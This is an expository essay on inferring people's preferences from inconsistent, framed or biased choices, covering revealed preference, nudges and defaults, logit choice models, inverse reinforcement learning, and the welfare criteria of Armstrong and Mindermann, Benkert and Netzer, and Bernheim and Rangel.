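# Learning what people want from choices that are inconsistent, varied and biased

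## How preferences are read from choices, and what goes wrong

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want from what they do. Economists infer preferences from purchases and insurance choices to predict demand and judge policies. Computer scientists infer them from demonstrations and ratings to build machines that act for people. In both fields, somebody then acts on these inferences. For example, a government sets a tax, an employer picks a default health plan for new staff, or a navigation service proposes a route. Here, *designer* means anyone who acts on such inferences, whether a policy maker, an employer, a platform or a learning system.

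The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a well-known account of the designer's task in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge steers people towards an option while leaving them free to take another, and its purpose is to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves*, compares a good nudge to a GPS device. The driver chooses the destination, but the device is better at finding the route. Sunstein accepts that this is paternalism, but about means rather than ends. One of his examples is Edna, a professor who thinks her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but has never got around to joining. When the university switches to automatic enrolment, she stays in and is glad.

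Edna is an easy case because the story includes what she wants. A designer usually sees only people's choices and has to infer their true preferences, meaning each person's ranking of the options by their own standard of welfare. Sunstein and the economist Robert Sugden disagree about what "as judged by themselves" means, and part of their dispute is whether everyone has such a ranking.

### From choices to a utility function

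The traditional method is to assume that people choose what they prefer and to infer their ranking of the options from their choices. Economists call the result revealed preference. The idea dates from 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice and drop mental states from the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most economists did not go that far, and today they mostly use the approach to derive rankings from observed choices and to test whether choices fit any ranking.

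That test is a consistency condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Its simplest form requires that a person who chooses x when y is available does not choose y from another set that contains x. Someone who picks tea from a menu of tea and coffee can switch to juice if it is added to the menu, but not to coffee. To allow for ties, a slightly looser version lets the person choose y from the other set as long as x would also be an acceptable choice there.

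The condition matters because of a theorem in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice*. When the number of options is finite, a person's choices satisfy the weak axiom if and only if they fit a ranking that is complete (it covers every pair) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z). A case with three options and no ties shows how the axiom leads to a ranking. Suppose a person who satisfies the axiom takes a over b, and b over c, when offered pairs. Offered all three, the person cannot take b, because a is available and the person chose a over b. The person cannot take c for the same reason, since b is available, and so must take a. Having taken a when c was available, the person must also take a when offered only a and c, so the pairwise choices form a ranking with no cycle.

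A ranking can be turned into a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that better options have higher numbers. One way is to count how many options each option is at least as good as, including itself. Here a gets 3, b gets 2 and c gets 1, and picking the option with the highest number on any menu reproduces the person's choices. The numbers are ordinal, meaning that only their order matters, so 100, 2 and 1 would work equally well. This kind of utility function therefore doesn't measure how much better a is than b, and using it doesn't require believing that the person calculates anything.

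This result is of limited use to a designer for two reasons. It concerns what the person *would* choose from every possible menu, and ten options already make 1,013 menus of two or more. It also covers only one of the assumptions the designer needs. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) distinguishes three: the person sees the same options as the observer, the person's choices fit some ranking, and that ranking is the one the person has in mind. The weak axiom tests the second assumption, but choices alone cannot test the other two.

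People can also fail a consistency check without making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken an apple if there had also been an orange. Her choices seem to show that she prefers nothing to an apple, and then an apple to nothing. Another visitor stays at a friend's house for tea, but leaves in a hurry on the next visit, when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Both people break the weak axiom because the observer described their options too coarsely. Taking the last apple is a different option from taking an apple and leaving some fruit, and staying for tea is a different option once the visitor has learned something about the friend.

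### Frames and choice reversals

Other inconsistencies are harder to explain away. People's choices change with the order of names on a ballot, or with which item an online shop has preselected. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, call such a feature a frame, meaning observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice. In their model, a choice depends on both the set of options A and the frame f, while in the classical model it depends only on A.

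Sunstein's example of Mary shows what a frame can do. Mary's employer enrols her automatically in a Bronze health plan, which is cheap and covers less. She likes it and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world the employer enrols the same Mary in the Gold plan, which costs more and covers more. She likes that too, and again does not switch. Both plans were open to her both times, so she has chosen Bronze over Gold in one frame and Gold over Bronze in the other. This is a choice reversal. In the general definition that Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, gives, a person picks different options in two situations although each pick was available in the other. No utility function that depends only on the plans can fit both choices. (A person who would choose the same plan under either default is a consistent chooser.)

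Salant and Rubinstein offer a simple model of how a default could produce this. The person has a utility for each option and adds a bonus to the default. If Gold is worth 5 to Mary, Bronze is worth 4, and the bonus is 2, she keeps Bronze when it is the default (6 against 5) and Gold when it is the default (7 against 4). If the bonus were only 0.5, she would end up with Gold either way, since 4.5 is less than 5. In this model, a reversal means that the gap between the options is smaller than the bonus, and Mary still prefers Gold when the bonus is set aside. The same choices also fit Sunstein's reading, in which she seems to have had no preference until the default gave her one.

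It also matters whether the designer records the frame. An observer who knows only that Mary sometimes chooses Bronze and sometimes Gold would, on the classical reading, call her indifferent between them. If the model with the bonus is right, that conclusion is wrong, and the observer has left out the evidence against it, which is that Mary chose the default each time.

Before the weak axiom can be applied to real choices, someone has to judge which features affect the value of the options and which are only frames. Salant and Rubinstein warn that some circumstances are relevant to a rational choice, and give the example of a matchmaker who picks a man for a particular woman. If the matchmaker picks a different man for another woman, the two choices are consistent, because the outcome is a different couple. For the same reason, the number of apples in Erna's basket is not just a frame.

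### Conflict, variety and constant bias

Mary's choices conflict, and the designer must decide which of them to believe, if any. Some evidence suggests that people regard such conflicts as their own mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave laboratory subjects an incentive to report which standard axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The subjects then chose among lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke an axiom they had picked. Many revised their choices to fit the axiom. This supports treating at least some inconsistency as a mistake, but it helps less with Mary, who is content in both worlds and might see nothing to revise.

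Another difficulty is that people want different things, and a designer often observes each of them only once. When an employer makes enrolment in a pension plan the default, for instance, enrolment rises, but each worker has faced only one of the two defaults, so no individual is on record as reversing their choice. The designer can tell from the totals that the default changed some workers' choices, but not which workers, or whether they want the same things as the rest. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) treats it as a basic fact about choice data that different people in what looks like the same situation typically choose differently, and that a model in which everyone takes the single best action cannot account for this.

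A bias is easiest to miss when it is the same in every observation, because the choices then never conflict. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and chooses A. An observer concludes that the chooser thinks A is the better candidate, but the chooser never read the files and just prefers whichever is on top. As long as the files are always in alphabetical order, the choices are consistent. Their more extreme case is a person who has a clear idea of what would make life good but, through some fault in the "operating system", always does the opposite. This person's choices never violate the weak axiom, yet the preference they reveal is the reverse of the true one.

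Consistent choices are evidence that a person follows a systematic procedure, but not that the procedure is a good one. Bernheim notes that choosing by running down a checklist also satisfies the weak axiom, whether or not the list has much to do with the person's objectives. He adds a case in which nobody makes a mistake. A man can split a sum of money equally with a partner or keep all of it, and he always splits it because keeping it would make him feel guilty. He might still be happier if someone else imposed the unequal division and spared him the guilt. Letting him choose whether to hand over the decision does not settle the matter, since he would feel responsible for that choice too. A planner acting on his behalf would be that someone else, so the man's consistent choices do not show which division the planner should pick.

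So a designer has to bring in assumptions from outside the choices. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) accept this but conclude that, with suitable extra assumptions, the same choices can reveal both what people prefer and how they fail to get it. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they describe such a failure as an action that people would not take if they could fully assess its consequences. The accuracy of these inferences depends on whether the extra assumptions are right.

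### Noisy choice and reward learning

In machine learning, the counterpart of a utility function is a reward function, which gives a number to each state of the world or to each action in it. A policy is a decision rule that gives the probability of each action in each state (economists use the word for taxes and regulations). Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In navigation, for example, it can be used to infer how drivers trade speed against safety or scenery, which they don't state when they type in a destination. Rawat and Rust report that researchers working with Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and that routes chosen with it were 16–24% better on the project's measure of quality.

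Drivers do not always take the best route by any reward function, so the learner needs a rule for how preference turns into imperfect behaviour. The usual one is the logit choice rule, which machine learning papers also call softmax or Boltzmann rationality. With two options it reads

P(choose x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))/σ))

where u is utility and σ is the amount of noise. If x is better by 1 and σ is 1, the person chooses x about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 raises that to 88%, and a gap of 0 makes it a coin toss. As σ shrinks towards zero the person nearly always takes the better option; as it grows, the choice approaches chance.

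A learner can also use the formula to infer utilities from choices. The logarithm of the odds equals the utility gap divided by σ, so a learner who sees a 73–27 split infers a gap of one σ. This gap measures how much better x is, while the weak axiom could show only that x is better. The extra information comes from the assumption about noise. The learner can recover only differences in utility, because adding 10 to every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. When actions have later consequences, the formula uses the total value an action leads to, and the learner still has to work out the reward at each step from that total.

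Economists derived the same rule separately. Daniel McFadden developed discrete choice models in the 1970s, and Rust extended them to sequences of choices in 1987. In these models, each option's utility has a part that the observer can model and a random part that only the chooser sees, and the chooser picks the option with the highest total. If the random parts follow an extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those given by the logit formula. Rawat and Rust show that a leading family of inverse reinforcement learning methods produces the same probabilities.

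But economists and machine learning researchers do not always interpret the noise in the same way. In the economists' model, a person who takes the apparently worse option 27% of the time is choosing correctly every time, for reasons the observer cannot see. Some early machine learning work, such as Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's 2007 paper, treats those choices as failures to optimise. A designer who overrides them therefore helps the person if they are mistakes, but does harm if the economists' model is correct.

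Suppose that 73 of 100 employees keep a Bronze plan that is the default and 27 switch to Gold. This split could have other explanations. Everyone may mildly prefer Bronze, by a gap of 1, and choose with noise. Or 73 people may firmly want Bronze and 27 firmly want Gold. Or everyone may find the plans equally good, with the default adding a bonus of 1, in which case applying the logit rule without accounting for the default would wrongly suggest that they prefer Bronze. Hiring another 10,000 employees under the same default would make the 73% more precise, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right. If the employer made Gold the default, 73% would choose Gold under the third explanation, while 73% would still choose Bronze under the first two. To tell the first two apart, the employer would have to watch the same people choose more than once.

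## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

The employer with the 73–27 split needed different data, not just more of the same, but even the right data about behaviour cannot always narrow the explanations down to one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a designer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not work out from this alone what the person wants.

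### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Their argument uses the terms of inverse reinforcement learning, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a policy that fixes one action for each state. A decision procedure p, which they call a planner, turns a reward function R into a policy π. In symbols,

p(R) = π

The learner is given the person's policy π and must infer their reward function R. The decision procedure p, which contains all of the person's good sense, biases and habits, is also unknown. Different combinations of p and R can produce the same π, just as different pairs of numbers can add up to ten.

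Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any reward function R and any policy π, some decision procedure p gives p(R) = π. One such procedure ignores the reward function and always produces π, which proves the theorem. Observed behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

That procedure may look like a cheat, but other procedures cause the same trouble. Take someone who eats a slice of cake every evening. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations that fit any behaviour whatever, and for the cake they come out like this:

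| Explanation | Reward for eating cake | Reward for skipping it | Decision procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Cake hater | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Eats cake whatever the rewards are |

A helper should stock the fridge with cake for the cake lover and remove the cake for the cake hater, but needn't do anything for the person who acts out of habit.

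The three explanations differ only in what would be good for her, so nothing she does or says can tell them apart. Suppose she skips the cake after a large dinner. The cake lover's reward function then gives 1 to skipping on those evenings, the cake hater's gives it −1, and the creature of habit has a slightly more complicated habit. The same adjustment works for any other observation. Asking her whether she likes cake doesn't help, because answering is also an action, and someone who always takes the worst action would give the worst answer too.

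Researchers already knew of milder ways in which behaviour fails to determine a reward function. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, for instance, doesn't matter because the ranking stays the same. Several reward functions can also make the same behaviour optimal in one environment, but watching a perfectly rational person in enough other environments can resolve this. Watching someone in more environments will not necessarily resolve the cake problem, which arises because the person may not be rational.

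Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how much harm a helper could do by acting on the wrong reward function. They measure it by regret, the gap between the total reward that the best policy would earn and the total that the helper's policy earns. Applying a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that for any policy π the helper might follow,

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

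Whatever policy the helper follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. For example, suppose the helper must either stock the fridge or empty it, and the right choice earns 1 while the wrong one earns −1. The largest possible regret is 2, and each choice has that regret under some reward function. Tossing a coin earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 whichever choice is right, and no other policy can guarantee a lower regret.

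This bounds the worst case without giving its probability. A helper who stocks the fridge takes a serious risk only if there is a real chance that the woman hates cake. Most people would put that chance near zero, and I think they would be right, but the helper has to supply that judgement because it can't be inferred from the record of her evenings.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not separate preferences from mistakes, although a preference for simplicity overcomes many similar impossibility results. Scientists use the same preference when many curves fit the same set of points, and they usually pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation, a pair (p, R), by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

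If a pair fits the behaviour, applying p to R generates that behaviour, so the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The three cake explanations come close to this minimum. Given a program for π, it takes only a line or two more to write "do π whatever the rewards are", or to give a reward of 1 to whatever π does and then pick the action with the highest reward.

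A realistic account of the person needs much more detail, because it has to describe her biases. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, shifts what people will pay for something. The account would have to include how strongly anchoring affects her and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and then do the same for all her other biases. A preference for short programs therefore favours the cake lover, the cake hater and the creature of habit over the account that most people would accept.

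Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are longer, and they support this with qualitative arguments. Proving it would require a formal definition of a reasonable account, which they point out would probably solve the original problem. Another of their results does not depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the realistic pair (p, R), and add an instruction to the decision procedure to reverse the signs back before it starts, the new pair produces exactly the same behaviour and is only a few characters longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

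These results depend on the choice of programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. One could design a language in which the realistic account has the code "00" and every other explanation is extremely long. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. The results hold for languages that can express basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, but nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. This gap in the theorem doesn't help a designer much, because they would need to know the right answer already to build a language in which it is short.

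Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help either. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the creature of habit is still among the simplest explanations, because it only carries out π and so takes no longer to run than π itself. Another proposal requires the reward function and the decision procedure to be about equally complex. This excludes all three cake explanations but allows mixtures, such as a person who acts from habit in half of all situations and maximises rewards in the other half.

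### What people already agree on

Kőszegi and Rabin make a parallel argument about extra assumptions in economics. Full rationality is one possible decision procedure, and assuming it amounts to picking the cake lover from the table. An economist who has to assume some procedure can also assume one that includes mistakes.

The extra assumption can also be about what people want. Suppose that after a run of heads, a gambler accepts worse odds to bet on tails. If we assume she cares only about the money, her choice shows that she has misjudged the chance of tails. Without that assumption, she might enjoy winning on tails.

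People regularly infer each other's preferences from behaviour, and their conclusions often match. Hardly anyone watching the woman with the cake would conclude that she hates it. Armstrong and Mindermann see no conflict with their theorem, which applies to human observers as much as to machines. If people reach similar conclusions from behaviour that fits every reward function, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which reward functions are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few of these assumptions, combined with enough data, would be enough to infer preferences. Methods that estimate people's biases statistically depend on such assumptions.

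It is less clear how far this agreement goes. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, the subjects who revised their choices to fit an axiom saw the same things as mistakes that economists do. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, whose subjects disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about lotteries. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a comparison of American and Indian adults and children, who explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People probably agree well enough to rule out the cake hater. They may not agree on how far someone eats cake for pleasure and how far from weak will, which a designer needs to know when deciding whether to move the cake to a higher shelf.

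### Working backwards from a known procedure

Rubinstein and Salant (2011), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioral Datasets*, set out a general method for cases where the designer knows the decision procedure. They assume that a person has a true ranking of the options and that irrelevant circumstances distort it. For each possible true ranking, a distortion function lists all the rankings that the person's behaviour might display. The designer collects the displayed rankings and keeps every true ranking that could have produced all of them.

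In Rubinstein and Salant's first example, a man chooses among a, b and c, which he always sees in alphabetical order. On Mondays he chooses c whenever it is available, and otherwise a. On Fridays he chooses a whenever it is available, and otherwise c. Rubinstein and Salant suppose that he is a satisficer, Herbert Simon's term for someone who goes through the options in order and takes the first one that is good enough. If none is good enough, he goes back and takes the best. His standard for what is good enough can change from day to day.

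On Mondays he goes past a and b to reach c, so neither is good enough and c must be better than both. When only a and b are available on a Monday, he has to go back for the better one, and he takes a. His true ranking is therefore c, a, b. On Fridays he is less demanding, so he stops at a before reaching c. How often he makes each choice doesn't affect the ranking. He would still prefer c if he shopped on four Fridays for every Monday and so took a over c four times out of five.

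A person's true ranking can even be one they never report. Rubinstein and Salant describe a voter who ranks three parties as Left, Centre, Right on one occasion and as Centre, Right, Left on another. Suppose his errors can only swap parties that are next to each other in his true ranking. On the first occasion he put Left two places above Right, which is too far for such a swap, so he really prefers Left to Right. By the same reasoning, the second occasion shows that he prefers Centre to Left, so his true ranking is Centre, Left, Right.

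In another of their examples, a person reports the ranking c, b, a, d and later d, b, a, c. Both reports put b above a, so a method that trusts only the choices that never conflict would conclude that the person prefers b to a. But suppose anyone who makes a large mistake, by reversing two options that are far apart, also reverses everything between them. The first report can't then be the true ranking, because reversing c and d would also have reversed b and a, and the second report has them in the same order. The only true rankings that fit both reports are c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c, and both put a above b. This assumption about mistakes is rather special, but the example shows how much can depend on the procedure that produces the choices.

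Sometimes the designer needs to know only the direction of a bias. If a shop highlights some products, and highlighting can only raise a product's appeal, then a customer who chooses an unhighlighted product over another must really prefer it, because the highlighting could not have caused that choice, however strong its effect.

Data can also rule out some procedures. The man's Monday choices do not fit a satisficer who cannot go back and has to settle for the last option he saw, because that person would have taken b over a. But such tests cannot replace normative assumptions, because for any procedure that fits the choices, the version with reversed signs fits them too and gives the opposite ranking.

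### Options that people overlook

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, study people who choose the best option they notice but may not notice every option. If there are no limits on what a person might overlook, her choices reveal nothing about her preferences, because she may have noticed only the option she picked. They therefore assume that removing an option she has not noticed does not change which options she notices.

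Suppose she buys laptop x when x, y and z are in stock, but buys z when y is sold out. If she had not noticed y, its absence would have made no difference and she would have bought x again. So she noticed y and preferred x to it. The designer can infer this only because her choices are inconsistent. If she had bought x both times, the designer could not tell whether she had rejected y or never noticed it.

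The assumption fits several common habits, such as looking only at the first page of search results or considering only the three cheapest suppliers. The designer can also test it, because choices fit the model only if they satisfy a weakened form of the weak axiom.

Real attention can be harder to model. In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, Conlon (2025) ran an experiment that assigned participants their preferences, so the right answers were known in advance. Participants reacted much more to some attributes of the options than to others. Telling them the value of a desirable attribute greatly increased their attention to it, even when they already knew the value. Economists often estimate preferences from how demand responds to information, a method that could be substantially biased in this experiment.

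### Finding the best frame

A designer who only wants to choose a frame may not need to know the person's whole ranking of the options. Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, ask when choices reveal the best frame, given that the designer knows the decision procedure. They count one frame as at least as good as another only if it leads to choices that are at least as good from every set of available options, under every true ranking that fits the data. The best frame must meet this standard against every other frame.

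They illustrate the problem with a person whose true ranking, unknown to the designer, is c, a, b, d. Suppose first that she is a satisficer, who takes the first good enough option she sees, and that her top two, c and a, are always good enough. The frame is the order in which she sees the options. If the order is alphabetical, she takes a whenever it is available, even if c is too. Without a she takes c, and without either she takes b over d. Her choices therefore fit the ranking a, c, b, d.

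The designer knows that the chooser is a satisficer with two acceptable options, and can work out that these are a and c and that b is better than d. But no order of presentation can reveal whether she prefers a or c, because she takes whichever of the two she sees first. The designer needs to know her preference to decide which one to show her first.

The man who shopped on Mondays and Fridays was also a satisficer, but his choices revealed his whole ranking because his standards changed. On a day when only c was good enough, he passed over a to choose it. Benkert and Netzer's satisficer has fixed standards, so she never has such a day.

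Now suppose the same person is shopping online. The four products appear on two pages of search results, two per page, and some may be out of stock. She takes the best available product on the first page, and turns to the second page only if both products on the first are out of stock. The frame is the pair of products on the first page.

When a and b are on the first page, her choices produce the ranking a, b, c, d. The designer learns that she prefers a to b, since she compared them on the same page, and c to d for the same reason. Her choice of a over c isn't evidence that she prefers a, because she didn't see c when she made it. Six true rankings are still possible, and they differ on which two products are best.

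The designer then puts a and d on the first page, and she displays a, d, c, b. This shows that she prefers a to d and c to b. Together, the two frames show that she prefers both a and c to both b and d, so a and c belong on the first page. Four rankings remain possible, because the designer still doesn't know how she ranks a against c or b against d. But this no longer matters, because she will make those comparisons herself when a and c share one page and b and d share the other.

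### When no amount of data will do

In economics, a preference is identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it. Benkert and Netzer prove that enough data will reveal a best frame if and only if the true ranking is identified. The designer may find such a frame before learning the whole ranking, as in the online example, but only if further data could reveal the rest.

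The proof assumes that for every true ranking there is some frame in which the person makes no mistakes. Suppose two true rankings lead to the same choices in every frame. A best frame would have to be free of mistakes for both rankings. But then a person with either ranking would choose according to it in that frame, so the two rankings would lead to different choices there, which contradicts the supposition.

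Benkert and Netzer also describe a property that makes the problem worse, which they call frame cancellation. Under this property, if a person's true ranking were instead the one she displays in one frame, she would still display the same rankings in every other frame. The satisficer has this property. For example, alphabetical order turns her true ranking into a, c, b, d, and showing c first turns either of these rankings into c, a, b, d.

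When a and b are on the first page, the online shopper displays the ranking a, b, c, d. If that were her true ranking, putting a and d on the first page would produce a, d, b, c. She actually displays a, d, c, b, and this difference lets the designer learn about her preference between b and c.

Under frame cancellation, any ranking a person displays might be her true one, and no further observation can rule this out. If a ranking is her true one, she made no mistakes in the frame where she displayed it. The designer therefore can't show that any frame is worse than another, let alone find the best. Frame cancellation also holds for someone who always takes the default out of two options. Mary kept Bronze when it was the default and Gold when that was the default. If she always keeps the default, her employer can learn nothing more from her choices between the plans.

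A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by removing the frame, for example by having no default and asking everyone to choose. Benkert and Netzer note that this is often impossible. Products have to appear in some order, and a country has to treat people who have said nothing about organ donation as either donors or non-donors.

Framing effects do not always involve a mistake. Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin's *Framing, Information, and Welfare* gives conditions for recovering preferences when the frame contains useful information. For example, an employee might keep a default plan because she thinks her employer chose it carefully. A designer who attributes this sensible choice to inertia may draw the wrong conclusions about her preferences.

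### How many observations it takes

When the ranking is identified, Benkert and Netzer measure how much data the designer needs by counting each frame as one observation. They assume that the designer watches enough choices in each frame to learn the whole displayed ranking. For the online shopper, two observations are usually enough, but three are necessary when the first page holds exactly half the products and that half is an odd number, such as three of six.

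For decision procedures in general, the number of observations needed can be as high as m! − 1, where m is the number of options and m! is the number of ways to rank them. This is 23 for four options and 3,628,799 for ten. Benkert and Netzer conclude that nudging can quickly become infeasible even when preferences are identified. The online shopper example suggests a less pessimistic reading, since Benkert and Netzer reach the upper limit with a procedure built for the purpose, in which an observation may eliminate only one ranking.

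These counts come from the 2015 working paper. The abstract of the published article, *Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2018), distinguishes procedures that let the designer learn what nudging requires from those that do not, and no longer mentions the quantity of information. The University of Zurich's summary of the article, *Nudging Does Not Necessarily Improve Decisions*, makes the same distinction. A diner who takes the first satisfactory meal on the menu reveals hardly anything about her preferences, while one who picks the best of the first three meals reveals something.

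A designer watching people order lunch may find it hard to tell which procedure they use to choose. Benkert and Netzer suggest using evidence from outside the choices, such as eye-tracking or records of what people looked at online. If the designer remains unsure, the choices may no longer identify a preference that they would identify if the procedure were known. In their example, there are two options and two frames. Under one procedure, the person chooses the better option in the first frame and the worse option in the second. Under the other procedure, the reverse happens. A designer who knew the procedure could learn the preference from a single choice, but one who considers both procedures possible can explain any set of choices with either of two opposite preferences, as with the cake lover and the cake hater. If a procedure identifies every preference on its own, however, the designer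 can still learn the preference after allowing for the possibility that the person makes no mistakes.

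## Trusting only the choices that never conflict

Working backwards from a decision procedure is risky when the designer does not know which procedure people use. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a method that does not require a decision procedure. They define a person's welfare directly in terms of choices, and they rank two options only if the person's choices between them never conflict. Mary kept the Bronze health plan under one default and the Gold plan under another, so this method does not rank those two plans. But suppose her employer also offers a Silver plan, and she never chooses it, under any default, when Bronze or Gold is available. The employer can then conclude that Silver is worse for her than either.

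This approach treats choice as the standard of welfare, not as evidence of a ranking in the person's head. Bernheim's practical justification is that if nobody can get someone to choose B over A without misleading, confusing or coercing them, that person is very probably better off with A. He also argues that people are entitled to run their own lives, so their choices deserve respect whether or not they lead to the most happiness.

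### How the ranking works

Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an "ancillary condition". This is their term for a frame, such as the default, the order of the options or the moment of choosing. They then define a relation P*:

x P* y if the person never chooses y in any situation where x is available

The person doesn't have to choose x in those situations, since she may choose a third option. If her choices satisfy the weak axiom and frames make no difference, P* is the same as ordinary revealed preference.

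One of their examples has no frames, only inconsistent choices from different menus:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| a, b | a |
| b, c | b |
| a, c | c |
| a, b, c | a |

This person never takes b when a is available, so a P* b. She never takes c when b is available, so b P* c. Even so, P* leaves a and c unranked, because her choices between them conflict. She takes c when only a and c are available, but a when b is available too.

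When all three options are available, a is the only one that no other option beats. When she can have only a or c, neither beats the other, so Bernheim and Rangel count both as optimal for her, even though she never takes a from that pair. They defend this with the case of a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever the shop stocks just one other flavour, but takes nothing when it stocks thirty. Taking nothing might be best for him, since he does so when he has the most options, or strawberry might be best, since he prefers it to every alternative when the choice isn't overwhelming.

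### Why P* cannot cycle

Suppose there were a cycle, with a P* b, b P* c and c P* a, and the person had to choose one of the three options. She could not choose a because c is available, b because a is available, or c because b is available. But she has to choose one, so the cycle is impossible. The same argument works for any number of options.

It depends on what she would do when offered all the options at once, which is why Bernheim and Rangel assume that the choice situations include every finite set of options. A designer who has seen only choices from pairs doesn't have this protection. Without the last row of the table, which records her choice from all three options, the woman's choices form a cycle of a over b, b over c and c over a, so every option looks worse than another.

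Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* is the sharpest criterion that never overrules a choice. A criterion overrules a choice if it ranks some other available option above the one the person took. Suppose that another criterion Q never does this, and that Q ranks x above y. Then the person never takes y when x is available, because Q would overrule that choice. This is the condition for x P* y. Every ranking in Q is therefore also in P*, and Q can differ only by leaving more pairs of options unranked.

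This respect for choice makes it hard for designers to justify picking a frame. Bernheim and Rangel show that changing the frame without changing the options is never clearly an improvement by P*. Edna's choice about her retirement plan changed with the default, so P* leaves joining and not joining unranked. To say that automatic enrolment made her better off, the university needs a reason to disregard the years in which she didn't join.

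We can still answer some questions with a ranking that has gaps. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim considers someone who would accept various amounts between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on the frame. Owning it is therefore worth between $3 and $5 to her. A programme that supplies the object for $2 is worth the money and one that costs $6 is not, but we can't tell from her choices whether one that costs $4 is.

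### Which choices to discard

Bernheim and Rangel allow the designer to discard some choices before working out P*. This can only add rankings, because it leaves fewer situations in which the person might have taken y over x. The reason they favour most for discarding a choice is evidence that the person misperceived the options. American visitors to Britain suffer many injuries and deaths because they look left before stepping into the road, even though they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping in front of a bus this way doesn't show that they want to be hit, so a designer should look instead at what they do when they notice the traffic.

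In this framework, a choice is a mistake if there is evidence that the person got the facts about the options wrong and the person chooses differently when there is no such evidence. Bernheim's later example shows why both conditions are necessary. Norma can have a red box of apples or a yellow box of pears. She takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas, which she likes better than apples. But she may also like pears better than apples, in which case she has chosen well by luck. Her choice is a mistake only if she would take the red box after looking inside both.

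If a designer defines a mistake as a choice against the person's true preferences, and infers those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes, the definition is circular. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this by using evidence about what people know and notice. A designer can ask Norma what she thinks is in the boxes, test whether savers understand compound interest, or track how far down a list people read. In their work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel cite evidence that addictive drugs disrupt the brain's system for predicting rewards when a user meets familiar cues. They therefore discard the choices users make near those cues and rely on the rest.

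None of this helps with Mary if she understands both health plans. Her employer might ask her to settle the matter by picking the default under which she would like to decide. Suppose she picks the Gold default and then keeps Gold. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice about choices is just another choice situation. Adding it to the record doesn't remove the conflict with her earlier choice of Bronze, and may create new conflicts. To use it to resolve the conflict, the employer would have to give it more authority than the Bronze choice. If the employer asks Mary to confirm that it should have more authority, her answer is another choice that needs the same authority, and so on without end.

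The setting can also bias such a choice. When people choose one thing in advance and another in the moment, they have to say in advance which of the two should count.

### Too few rankings, or the wrong ones

A single conflicting choice is enough to remove a ranking. If a man chooses tea over coffee a thousand times, and coffee over tea once in a frame that nobody has reason to discard, P* leaves tea and coffee unranked. Bernheim and Rangel concede that conflicts might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide" if every conceivable situation counted. They find that even in a standard model of people who overweight the present, P* may settle only short-term questions, such as procrastination, and not retirement saving.

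One of their replies is a proof that P* approaches the standard ranking as departures from standard behaviour become small. Here "small" means that every choice is close to the best available option. Even a rare departure can be large, so the theorem helps with the tea drinker only if he finds coffee nearly as good as tea. They also suggest keeping the choices that form a coherent pattern and ignoring isolated anomalies, which would exclude his one coffee. But they admit that any choice is coherent when viewed alone, and they have no general rule for how narrow a pattern can be.

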